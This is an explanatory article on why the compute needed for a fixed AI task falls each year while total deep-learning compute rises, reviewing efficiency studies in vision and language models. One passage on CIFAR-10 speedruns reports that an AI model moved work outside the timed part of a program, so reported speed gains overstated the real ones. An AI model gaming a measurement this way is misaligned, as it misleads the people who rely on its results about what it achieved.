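# Why a given AI task needs less compute each year while deep learning as a whole uses more

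## How can one task need less compute while the field needs more?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs called neural networks learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A network has many adjustable values, called parameters, and training consists of running data through the network and adjusting those values to reduce its errors. The language models behind today's chatbots are trained this way, as are most image and speech recognition systems. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which researchers call compute.

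Since the early 2010s, researchers have kept finding ways to reach a given level of performance with less compute, while developers have used more and more compute to train their largest models and run them for users. Both trends can hold at once because the first concerns the compute that a single fixed task needs, while the second concerns the total compute that developers choose to use on everything, including tasks that no earlier model could do.

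### Counting compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, defines training compute as the total number of operations performed during training. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a computer's speed. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second completes about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, and ten such chips complete the same amount in 2.4 hours.

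Developers need compute once to train a model, and again every time someone uses it, which is called inference. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on methods for studying how models scale, gives a common rule of thumb that running a language model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Training takes about 6, because it adds a correcting pass that needs another 4. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. A 1,000-token answer from the finished model takes about 2 × 10^13 FLOP, so the inference compute equals the training compute after three billion such answers.

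Researchers define a "fixed task" by choosing a test and a score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. One well-known benchmark is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) uses a score of 79.1% on ImageNet, counting an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in deep learning, performed at that level. The fixed-performance compute for this task at a given date is the least compute with which anyone can reach 79.1% at that date.

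Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a method gets from a given amount of compute, so it improves when the same performance takes less compute. The idea comes from classic computer science. Some methods of sorting a list of n items take around n² steps, while quicksort takes around n log n on average. For a million items, that is 10^12 steps versus about 20 million. Neural networks give approximate answers and have no equally clear measure of difficulty, so Hernandez and Brown held the score constant and compared the compute needed to reach it. They also avoided raw scores because these are hard to compare with each other. A rise from 89% to 94% accuracy removes a little under half of the errors, while a rise from 94.99% to 99.99%, also five points, removes all but one error in 500.

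### How better methods shift the curve

On a graph of performance against training compute, where each step to the right is a tenfold increase in compute, the points for any one method form a rising curve. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to that curve, for how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave a simplified hypothetical example in which a model costing $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Real scaling laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but they are patterns in past data and may break down at scales that nobody has tried.

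Now suppose someone finds a method that is twice as efficient. The whole curve moves to the left, and the 40% score costs $5 million instead of $10 million. A developer can either get the same score with less compute or get a higher score for the same budget. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the first the access effect and the second the performance effect. In Amodei's example, $10 million now buys what $20 million bought before, a score of about 46%.

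The same picture fits in one line of algebra. Write performance as p = f(b), where b is the compute budget in FLOP. A method that is g times as efficient at every scale gives

f_new(b) = f_old(g × b).

A budget of b/g therefore reaches the score that used to take b, and a budget of b reaches the score that used to take g × b. If the budget is in dollars, cheaper chips also move the curve to the left. Pilz and colleagues treat the price of hardware as a separate step that converts dollars into operations, and counting in FLOP leaves that step out.

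Using a better method to raise the score instead of saving compute gains little when performance is already close to its limit. Programs that read handwritten digits have exceeded 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better method can hardly raise the score and mostly reduces the compute needed to match it. On tasks where no such limit is in sight, a developer has a reason to keep the same compute budget and take the higher score.

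The factor g has a name, the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, worked out how to calculate it for techniques that developers apply after the main training run:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the higher score that the same compute gives with the technique.
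3. Estimate the compute C′ that would reach this higher score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A technique has a gain of 5 if it helps as much as multiplying training compute by five would. The measure covers only training compute, so it leaves out any extra resources the technique needs elsewhere. One surveyed technique generates 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and submits the one that a second model rates highest. Its gain was more than 26, but it multiplied inference compute by about 200.

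A single number can describe the gain only if the old and new curves are parallel. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead make the gain a function of compute, f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) to match what the old method achieves with C. They compared the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reads the gain off their curves as 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A statement such as "methods have become ten times more efficient" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the scale of compute and the older method used for comparison.

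Effective compute combines the two trends in one figure by multiplying actual compute by the efficiency gain since a reference date. Hernandez and Brown took an estimate that the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and multiplied it by their own estimate of a 25-fold efficiency gain over the same period to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They considered this more speculative than the rest of their paper, since the 25-fold gain was measured in image recognition and most of the largest runs were for other tasks. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, defines effective compute more broadly, to include the gain in FLOP per dollar. That makes sense for a calculation that starts from money, but one that starts from FLOP already reflects cheaper chips, so including the gain would count it twice.

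Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can sharply reduce the compute needed to match a score the larger model has already reached. But as Epoch AI points out, it does not let a developer use the largest budget to surpass the best existing models, because there is no better model to learn from. Published compute figures for the small model also usually leave out the compute that went into the large one.

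### What "rising compute requirements" can mean

People who say that AI's compute requirements are rising may have any of three quantities in mind.

People who say the field needs more compute may mean the size of the largest training run. This figure gets the most attention, but it normally covers only the final run, not the experiments and failed attempts before it. The gap between the final run and a company's total compute can be wide. The Chinese company DeepSeek said that training its V3 model cost about $6 million. Amodei, a competitor, cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion.

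People who say the field needs more compute may mean that a better score takes more compute than a worse one at the same date. In the coding example, moving along one date's curve from $10 million to $100 million raises the score from 40% to 60%. This difference in compute exists even if methods don't improve and budgets never grow.

Or they may mean the field's total compute for training, experiments and inference, whether counted at one company or across all the world's AI chips. This total could keep rising after the largest training run stopped growing, for instance because more people were using the finished models.

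None of these is the same as the compute a task requires. A training run shows how much compute a developer used, but less might have been enough. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI doubts that the comparison reflects genuine progress in methods, and the simpler explanation is that Grok 4 used more compute than it needed. If Grok 4 had needed all of it, the requirement would have fallen fivefold in a month, a pace that would compound to a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Even the lowest training compute known to reach a score is only an upper limit on the compute that score requires.

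### Both trends in one calculation

In a hypothetical example, a task needs 10^24 FLOP of training compute today, and that amount falls by a factor of 3 each year. The largest training run also uses 10^24 FLOP today, but its compute grows by a factor of 4 each year.

| Year | Compute the task needs (FLOP) | Largest training run (FLOP) | Effective compute of that run (FLOP at year-0 efficiency) |
|---|---|---|---|
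| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^27 |

Effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 4 = 12 each year, or 1,728 over three years. In year 0 the task uses all of the largest run's compute. By year 3 the largest run is 64 times bigger, and the task would use less than a thousandth of its compute. With the better methods, a developer could have reached the old score using 1/27 of the training compute, or kept the budget at 10^24 FLOP and gained as much as a 27-fold larger budget would have given under the old methods. The developer in the table used the better methods and raised the budget too.

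The chosen rates are close to published ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an efficiency improvement of about 3 times a year for language models, with a possible range of 2 to 6, and Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1 times a year in the training compute of notable models. The efficiency rate is much less certain than the growth rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that estimates of it differ by an order of magnitude across sources. Neither column depends on the other, so the calculation works for any pair of rates but cannot show whether the savings cause the growth.

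### Adding up the tasks

The largest run is only one part of the field's compute. For the whole, let c_i be the compute for one use of task i, and n_i the number of times that people use AI for it. Then

total compute = c_1 × n_1 + c_2 × n_2 + c_3 × n_3 + …

The same formula covers training if producing a model counts as a task, with c_i as the compute per training run and n_i as the number of runs. A task's total compute grows whenever its number of uses rises by a larger factor than its compute per use falls.

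Suppose the world uses AI for two things. Drafting a short reply takes 10^13 FLOP, and people ask for 10 billion replies a year. Fixing a fault in a large program takes 10^17 FLOP, and people ask for 100,000 fixes a year. The total is 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. A year later, both tasks need a third of the compute per use. Requests for replies have doubled, and requests for fixes have risen 50-fold because the fixes are now good enough to rely on. Compute for replies has fallen from 10^23 to 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, but compute for fixes has risen from 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^23. The total has more than doubled, even though each reply and each fix needs less compute.

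AI also takes on new tasks. Tadepalli, writing about AI that carries out AI research, separates efficiency, the output per unit of compute on tasks that AI already performs, from capability, the share of tasks that it can perform. In the sum above, efficiency lowers the c_i of existing tasks and capability adds new terms. These new terms tend to be large at first. OpenAI, in its 2020 summary of Hernandez and Brown's results, described a two-stage pattern in which a new capability takes a large amount of compute to obtain and refined versions then need much less. The field's total at any time therefore includes older tasks that need much less compute than they first did, along with new ones that still need nearly their initial amount.

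The list of tasks also grows when users demand better answers to the same questions, because a task is defined here partly by the score required. Reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they reply, use more inference compute than models that reply immediately.

### Two readings of "gains fall over time"

The claim that efficiency gains fall over time is ambiguous. It can mean that the compute needed for a task falls, as in the table, or that the improvements shrink, so a method that once became three times more efficient in a year now improves by much less.

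The compute a task needs can keep falling while efficiency progress slows. Suppose a task needs 10^24 FLOP, and its efficiency improves by a factor of 3 in the first year, 2 in the second and 1.5 in the third. The compute needed falls every year, to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP at the end, but the cumulative gain is 9 instead of the 27 that a constant factor of 3 would give. Slowdowns are better measured by the yearly improvement factor than by the FLOP saved, because the savings shrink even when progress is steady. At a constant factor of 3, the task saves 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP in the first year and only 7.4 × 10^22 in the third.

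## How much less training compute do fixed tasks in vision, translation and games need?

Hernandez and Brown made the first systematic measurement of how the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls in deep learning. Their 2020 paper covers image recognition in detail and gives rougher figures for translation and two games. Training a network to AlexNet's level on ImageNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, which they describe as a halving every 16 months.

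### Retraining seven years of image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown trained 15 published networks, including AlexNet, from scratch on ImageNet, mostly with existing open-source code. They noted how many epochs (full passes through the training images) each network needed to match AlexNet's final score of 79.1%. They calculated the compute by multiplying the FLOP per image by the images per epoch and the number of epochs.

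AlexNet takes 0.77 billion operations to process one image, and training roughly triples that because of the correcting pass. With 1.28 million images and 90 epochs, the total is

3 × 0.77 × 10^9 × 1.28 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP.

EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, takes 0.39 billion operations per image and matched AlexNet after four epochs, for a total of 6 × 10^15 FLOP. Hernandez and Brown got the figures from its developers rather than retraining this network themselves.

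Six networks held the record at some point. The dates come from OpenAI's summary of the results.

| Network | Date | Epochs to match AlexNet | Operations per image (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 2.7 × 10^17 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 6.1 × 10^16 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 2.4 × 10^16 | 11 |
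| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 × 10^15 | 44 |

GoogLeNet uses more compute per image than AlexNet but needs less training compute overall because it learns in far fewer epochs. The ShuffleNets reduced training compute mainly by using less per image.

More accurate networks did not always need less compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. VGG-11, from 2014, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but took about 40% more compute to match it. ResNet-50 was more accurate still, but needed twice as much compute as GoogLeNet to reach AlexNet's level. Several of the records for least compute came from MobileNet and the first ShuffleNet, which were designed to save compute on mobile devices.

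For comparison, Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would give an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. The two gains multiply, so if the price of an operation fell in line with Moore's law, training a network to AlexNet's level became about 480 times cheaper.

Hernandez and Brown did not isolate what each new technique contributed, but they had partial evidence. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, had cut the compute needed to match another image classifier, Inception, by a factor of 14. Shrinking ResNet-50 to a size better suited to reaching AlexNet's score cut its compute by a factor of 2.1. EfficientNet's developers credited much of its performance to an automated search over network designs, and it needed 1.8 times less compute than ShuffleNet v2. Multiplying these factors may not give the combined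 saving, because techniques can overlap or depend on one another.

### Other tasks

Hernandez and Brown made the same kind of comparison for a higher score on ImageNet, for translation from English to French, and for the games Go and Dota 2.

| Level to match | Newer system | Reduction factor | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, images | EfficientNet-b1 | 10 | 4 years | 17 months |
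| Seq2Seq, translation | Transformer | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
| GNMT, translation | Transformer | 9 | 1 year | 4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | AlphaZero | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | OpenAI Five Rerun | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

ResNet-50's level is 92.9% on ImageNet, measured the same way as AlexNet's 79.1%. The halving time is almost the same for both levels. This surprised Hernandez and Brown, who had worried that the rate would depend heavily on the score they chose. The factor of 10 for ResNet-50's level is less certain than the factor of 44 for AlexNet's, because the compute figures OpenAI published for the same two networks differ by a factor of about 23.

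The translation estimates come from published figures, not from retraining the models. Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, took about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP for its full training run, and according to its developers it reached Seq2Seq's score about 20% of the way through. It therefore matched Seq2Seq with about 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP, or 61 times less compute. Translation seems to have improved much faster than image recognition, but each translation figure compares only two systems.

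The game results are weaker evidence because they cover a year or less, and most of the progress in each came from one research group improving its own system. A 25-day halving time would compound to a factor of about 25,000 in a year, and a single comparison over two months is not enough reason to expect that. The Dota figure is also hard to interpret because OpenAI trained the original system for 10 months while the game's rules changed about every two weeks, so some of its compute went into adapting to new versions of the game. The rerun trained only on the final version. Hernandez and Brown could not say how much of the fivefold saving this explains.

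Researchers had put a great deal of effort into all of these tasks and made obvious progress on them. Hernandez and Brown thought the training compute needed for similar tasks would fall at similar rates, but they left open whether the same techniques would help as much on other tasks, such as some reasoning tasks.

### How fragile is the factor of 44?

The 44-fold reduction in training compute depends heavily on when AlexNet's training stops. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and the remaining 28 added only 0.3 percentage points. If its developers had stopped at 62 epochs, the same calculation would have given a 30-fold reduction.

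Measured efficiency also depends on the learning rate, which sets how much a network's parameters change at each step of training. The usual schedule kept the learning rate constant for 30 epochs and then cut it to a tenth. Many networks reached AlexNet's score at epoch 31, just after the cut, so their results reflected the schedule more than the networks' design. Hernandez and Brown replaced this schedule with a smoother one for every network except AlexNet. This often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, although final accuracy hardly changed. EfficientNet's developers made a similar adjustment for their four-epoch result, shortening the initial phase, in which the learning rate builds up, from five epochs to one.

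Better training schedules are an improvement in method, so it is reasonable to count them toward the 44-fold gain. But AlexNet might also have reached its score sooner with a schedule tuned for speed, in which case part of that gain was already possible in 2012.

The figure of 6 × 10^15 FLOP also leaves out compute used in development, such as the automated search behind EfficientNet. Someone who only wants to train the finished design can ignore that compute, but the search added to the total used by the field as a whole.

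### Why Hernandez and Brown think they understate progress

Despite these problems, Hernandez and Brown believe that 44 is too low as a measure of algorithmic progress in image recognition, mainly because the method only measures savings made after a system first reaches the chosen score. No earlier system had matched AlexNet's performance, and scaling up the methods of 2011 to match it might have taken far more compute than AlexNet used, but the figure of 44 excludes any such saving.

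Hernandez and Brown suggest that new capabilities might represent an efficiency gain of 100 times or more that their method misses, and they give Go as an example. DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games, could in principle have been scaled up to play Go, but matching AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. For older programs that try every possible move, the factor is too large to mean much. This is an argument and not a measurement, since nobody has trained such enormous versions of the older systems. Scaling laws could give an estimate, but only by extending a curve well beyond the data.

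Smaller factors may also make the measured saving in compute too low. AlexNet's developers optimised it for the score used as the target, while the developers of the other networks aimed for higher scores. The retrained AlexNet also started from better initial parameter values than the 2012 original, which probably made the baseline look more efficient than it was. Counting operations also misses any gain from using less precise arithmetic or keeping chips busier.

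The same reasoning applies to Hernandez and Brown's estimate that effective compute rose 7.5-million-fold. This is the increase needed to scale 2012 models up to 2018 capabilities with more data and some tuning but no new ideas. The estimate includes an efficiency factor of 25, which comes from ShuffleNet v2 because EfficientNet did not appear until 2019. Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was more likely too low than too high, because translation had become about 60 times more efficient in three years and none of the measurements included the first appearance of a capability.

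### The problem of choosing a threshold

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) object to measuring progress at a single score. An old method can reach an easy score with some extra compute, which makes better algorithms look unimportant. For a hard score, the old method might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute, so better algorithms seem to explain almost all of the progress.

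They instead fitted a statistical model to the published results of about a hundred image classifiers. They used top-1 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if the network's single best guess is right. Leaving out random error, the model is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. A network with plenty of compute but too little data still scores badly, because one small factor keeps the product small. The compute term is

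C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute),

with compute measured relative to AlexNet's.

The halving time follows from the last two coefficients. Each year of better methods adds 0.159 to C, while halving the compute subtracts 0.154 × ln 2, or about 0.107. Better methods therefore make up for a halving of compute in 0.107/0.159 = 0.67 years, or eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on resampled versions of their data, the halving time averaged nine months.

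Halving every nine months compounds to a factor of about 650 over seven years, compared with the 44 that Hernandez and Brown found. But the 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4 to 25 months, and halving every 25 months would give a factor of only 10 over the same period. As Epoch AI points out in its summary of the paper, the estimate is consistent with Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months. The model also assumes a constant rate, because the data were too sparse to show whether progress had sped up or slowed down.

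Erdil and Besiroglu used the fitted model to calculate the halving time at several accuracy levels, to test how much the threshold matters.

| Top-1 accuracy to reach | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

The halving time varies by a factor of more than ten depending on the accuracy threshold, but nearly all of that variation comes from thresholds near the limit of what anyone has achieved. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was about 63%, and the best networks trained on ImageNet alone reached about 87%. Between 60% and 80%, the choice of threshold hardly affects the halving time, which fits with Hernandez and Brown's similar results for AlexNet and ResNet-50. At 88%, the model has to estimate how much compute 2012 methods would have needed for a score that even recent networks could barely reach, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn against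 trusting the model far outside its data.

The choice of AlexNet's score, a low threshold, can explain very little of the gap between 9 and 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest it as a partial reason for Hernandez and Brown's slower rate, but their own model gives 7.7 months at a score slightly below AlexNet's. Their other explanation is that retrained networks benefit from newer software libraries, which would make old designs look better than they were. That is harder to judge, because a faster library mostly shortens a training run without changing the number of operations. The two studies also used different networks. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded retrained versions and any design found by automated search, including EfficientNet.

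The fitted model also gives estimates of how much algorithms, compute and data each contributed to the rise in accuracy. Better algorithms accounted for an estimated 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a network from 2016, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later and much larger network. Over the whole period, Epoch AI attributes roughly 45% of the improvement to better algorithms, 45% to more compute and 10% to more data.

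### Has anyone updated these measurements?

No newer study has replaced these two for ImageNet. In 2020, OpenAI set up a page called *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* to keep a public record of the most efficient networks, and invited researchers to submit results. As of January 2025, the page had not changed since June 2020, and its latest entry was still EfficientNet. Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, includes no new measurement for vision between August 2025 and September 2026. Tadepalli, writing in October 2026, still uses Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate.

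The closest thing to an update comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, Jordan (2024) trained a network to 94% accuracy with 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP. The best method of 2011 used 26 times as much compute and reached only 80.5%. The reduction in compute at a fixed score of 80.5% must therefore be greater than 26-fold, though nobody has measured how much greater. Jordan's later program, in *CIFAR-10 Airbench* (2024), reduced the compute for 94% to 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP.

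Since then the published records have been in seconds on one type of chip, which doesn't measure compute directly, because a program can run faster either by doing less arithmetic or by using the chip better. Jordan's later program took 2.59 seconds, and the next record, by Hiverge, took 1.98. The research group Fulcrum then gave Hiverge's program to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which cut the time to 1.83 seconds, as Fulcrum reports in *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026). Much of the saving came from training on smaller versions of the images at first, which reduces the arithmetic. But the model had also moved some work outside the timed part of the program, and Fulcrum had to undo such changes to measure the real gain.

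*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes AI agents that cut the time needed to train a network to 96% accuracy from 26.4 to 25.1 seconds. One change was to skip most of the accuracy checks during training, which saves time but doesn't reduce the compute the network needs to learn.

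## How fast does the training compute for a fixed level of language ability fall?

The usual estimate for language models is that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. Later estimates are mostly higher. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. The range is wide partly because there is little data and partly because the studies measure different things.

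As in image recognition, researchers can estimate the rate in two ways. One is to choose a level of ability and fit a line through the models that had reached it with the least training compute by each date. This needs few assumptions but often relies on only a few models. The other is to fit a statistical model to many AI models at once, which uses more of the data but can give a badly wrong rate if the formula is wrong.

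### A halving every eight months

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023. They gathered more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, and found the information they needed for 231. The fixed task is to predict the next token in three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia plus the Penn Treebank. The score is the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that comes next.

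They started from a published scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, and the other letters are fitted constants. To add progress over time, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective amounts that grow exponentially:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t),

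where t is the time in years since a reference date. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at a rate of g_N + g_D even if nobody uses more actual compute. The compute needed for a fixed loss therefore halves every ln 2/(g_N + g_D) years.

The fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, or a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that predicted best had a median halving time of 7.8 months. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval with updated data and got a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year, but the central estimate didn't change. The 8.4-month figure is still a common baseline, and Tadepalli used it as recently as October 2026.

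The estimate covers pre-training, the main training run in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason step by step. It also counts better training data as progress, because the formula cannot separate better data from better use of the same data.

Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that compute requirements fell by a factor of about 22,000. This figure is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues did not see even a 10,000-fold fall in their data, because models trained in 2014 used too little compute for anyone to match them later with 10,000 times less. Better methods and larger training runs also tended to arrive together, which makes it hard to tell how much of the fall in loss came from each.

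### What if some laboratories have better methods than others?

In this formula, efficiency depends only on the date, so all laboratories are assumed to have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this assumption is hard to believe and could bias the estimate in either direction. The bias can arise because laboratories decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments.

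The problem is easiest to see with data alone. Leaving out the model's size and the constant E, the formula becomes

ln L = constant − β × ln D − c × t − β × ε,

where c is the yearly improvement at a fixed amount of data and ε is how far a laboratory's methods are above or below the average for that date. The rate of progress is c/β. Since nobody observes ε, the fit leaves it out, and its effect can end up in the estimate of β.

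If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data, some of the benefit of their methods looks like a benefit of data, so the estimate of β is too high and the estimated rate of progress is too low. Both errors reverse if a laboratory with better methods can release the leading model with a modest amount of data and has no reason to use more.

Whitfill finds some evidence that the estimated rate is too high. Experiments that keep the methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. If the true value is 0.37, the fit overstates the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. Correcting the whole estimate by that factor would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years, and efficiency would improve by about 12% a year instead of nearly tripling.

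Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values could differ for many other reasons. One likely reason is that Ho and colleagues' preferred version leaves out E, the floor under the loss, which their data could not estimate precisely. Leaving it out makes both β and c smaller, though their ratio can stay about right. Dividing this smaller c by a β from a formula that includes E would make progress look slower than it was. Selection could still matter a great deal. Whitfill simulated data with a true rate of 45% a year, using the real dataset sizes and dates. A correlation of 0.5 between data and the quality of methods lowered the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. These figures depend heavily on how much the simulated laboratories differ.

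*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates the effects of compute, release period and developer separately. It uses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Compared with the models of small developers, Microsoft's were about 60 times as compute-efficient and DeepSeek's were 2.3 times as efficient. Even within one company, after adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

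The progress shared by all developers was a factor of 7.5 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. Their midpoints are about 20 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5 times a year. That is close to the older baseline, but the agreement is weak because the coefficients imply that the whole gain had appeared by the middle period. For the 122 models from major developers, the coefficients imply a gain of only a factor of 2.2, which is not statistically distinguishable from no gain. The developer terms also do not fully solve Whitfill's problem, since a company can still choose each model's compute after seeing how well that model's methods work.

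Another study from the same month points to slower change. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each amount of pre-training compute. Up to March 2025, this score was fairly stable from one period to the next on four of six benchmarks, though it kept rising in mathematics. A stable score at a given amount of compute implies that the compute needed to reach that score isn't falling. But the later periods lasted only three months each. If compute requirements fall by a factor of 3 a year, they fall by a factor of 1.3 in three months. By Mertens and colleagues' estimate of how scores rise with compute, that would add about two percentage points on MMLU-Pro for a model scoring 50%, a gain that a comparison between neighbouring periods could easily miss.

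### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models reach the top scores, which makes long trends hard to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ the S-shaped function that Erdil and Besiroglu also used. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the same tests, the fit can place models on one scale even if they have no test in common. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

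To get from capability to efficiency, they assumed that

C = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of more compute and b the quality of a model's methods and data. They estimated k from three families of models by Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Within a family, Meta used the same methods and data for models of different sizes, so better methods cannot pass for a benefit of compute. This avoids the main problem that Whitfill described, at least in estimating k. The average k was 0.168. Among models that set a new record for capability, b then rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 a year.

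The weak point is that k comes from only 12 models. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly fall in compute, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a twentyfold yearly fall. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. They also tried several other methods.

| Method | Fall in training compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the Llama families, record-setting models for capability | 6× | 1–50× |
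| k from the Llama families, record-setting models for efficiency | 9× | 3–40× |
| Distilled models included | 5× | 2–40× |
| k from all models, record-setting models for capability | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Cheapest models within a narrow band of capability | 10× | 2–400× |

Estimating k from all models uses far more data but tends to underestimate the rate. Newer models have both more compute and better methods, so the estimate of k includes some of the benefit of those methods. The regression on compute and date also has trouble separating these two trends, but it gives one of the highest rates. The choice of estimation method changes the rate by a factor of seven, before counting the uncertainty within each one.

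### Following the cheapest model at each level

In December 2025, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher. The paper takes training compute from Epoch AI and ability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At every five-point step on the index, Scher found the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line fitted through these models gives the yearly fall in compute.

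| Index score to reach | Fall in training compute per year | Models on the line | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16× | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 |
| 10 | 70× | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 |
| 15 | 11× | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 |
| 20 | 8.6× | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 |
| 25 | 210× | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 |
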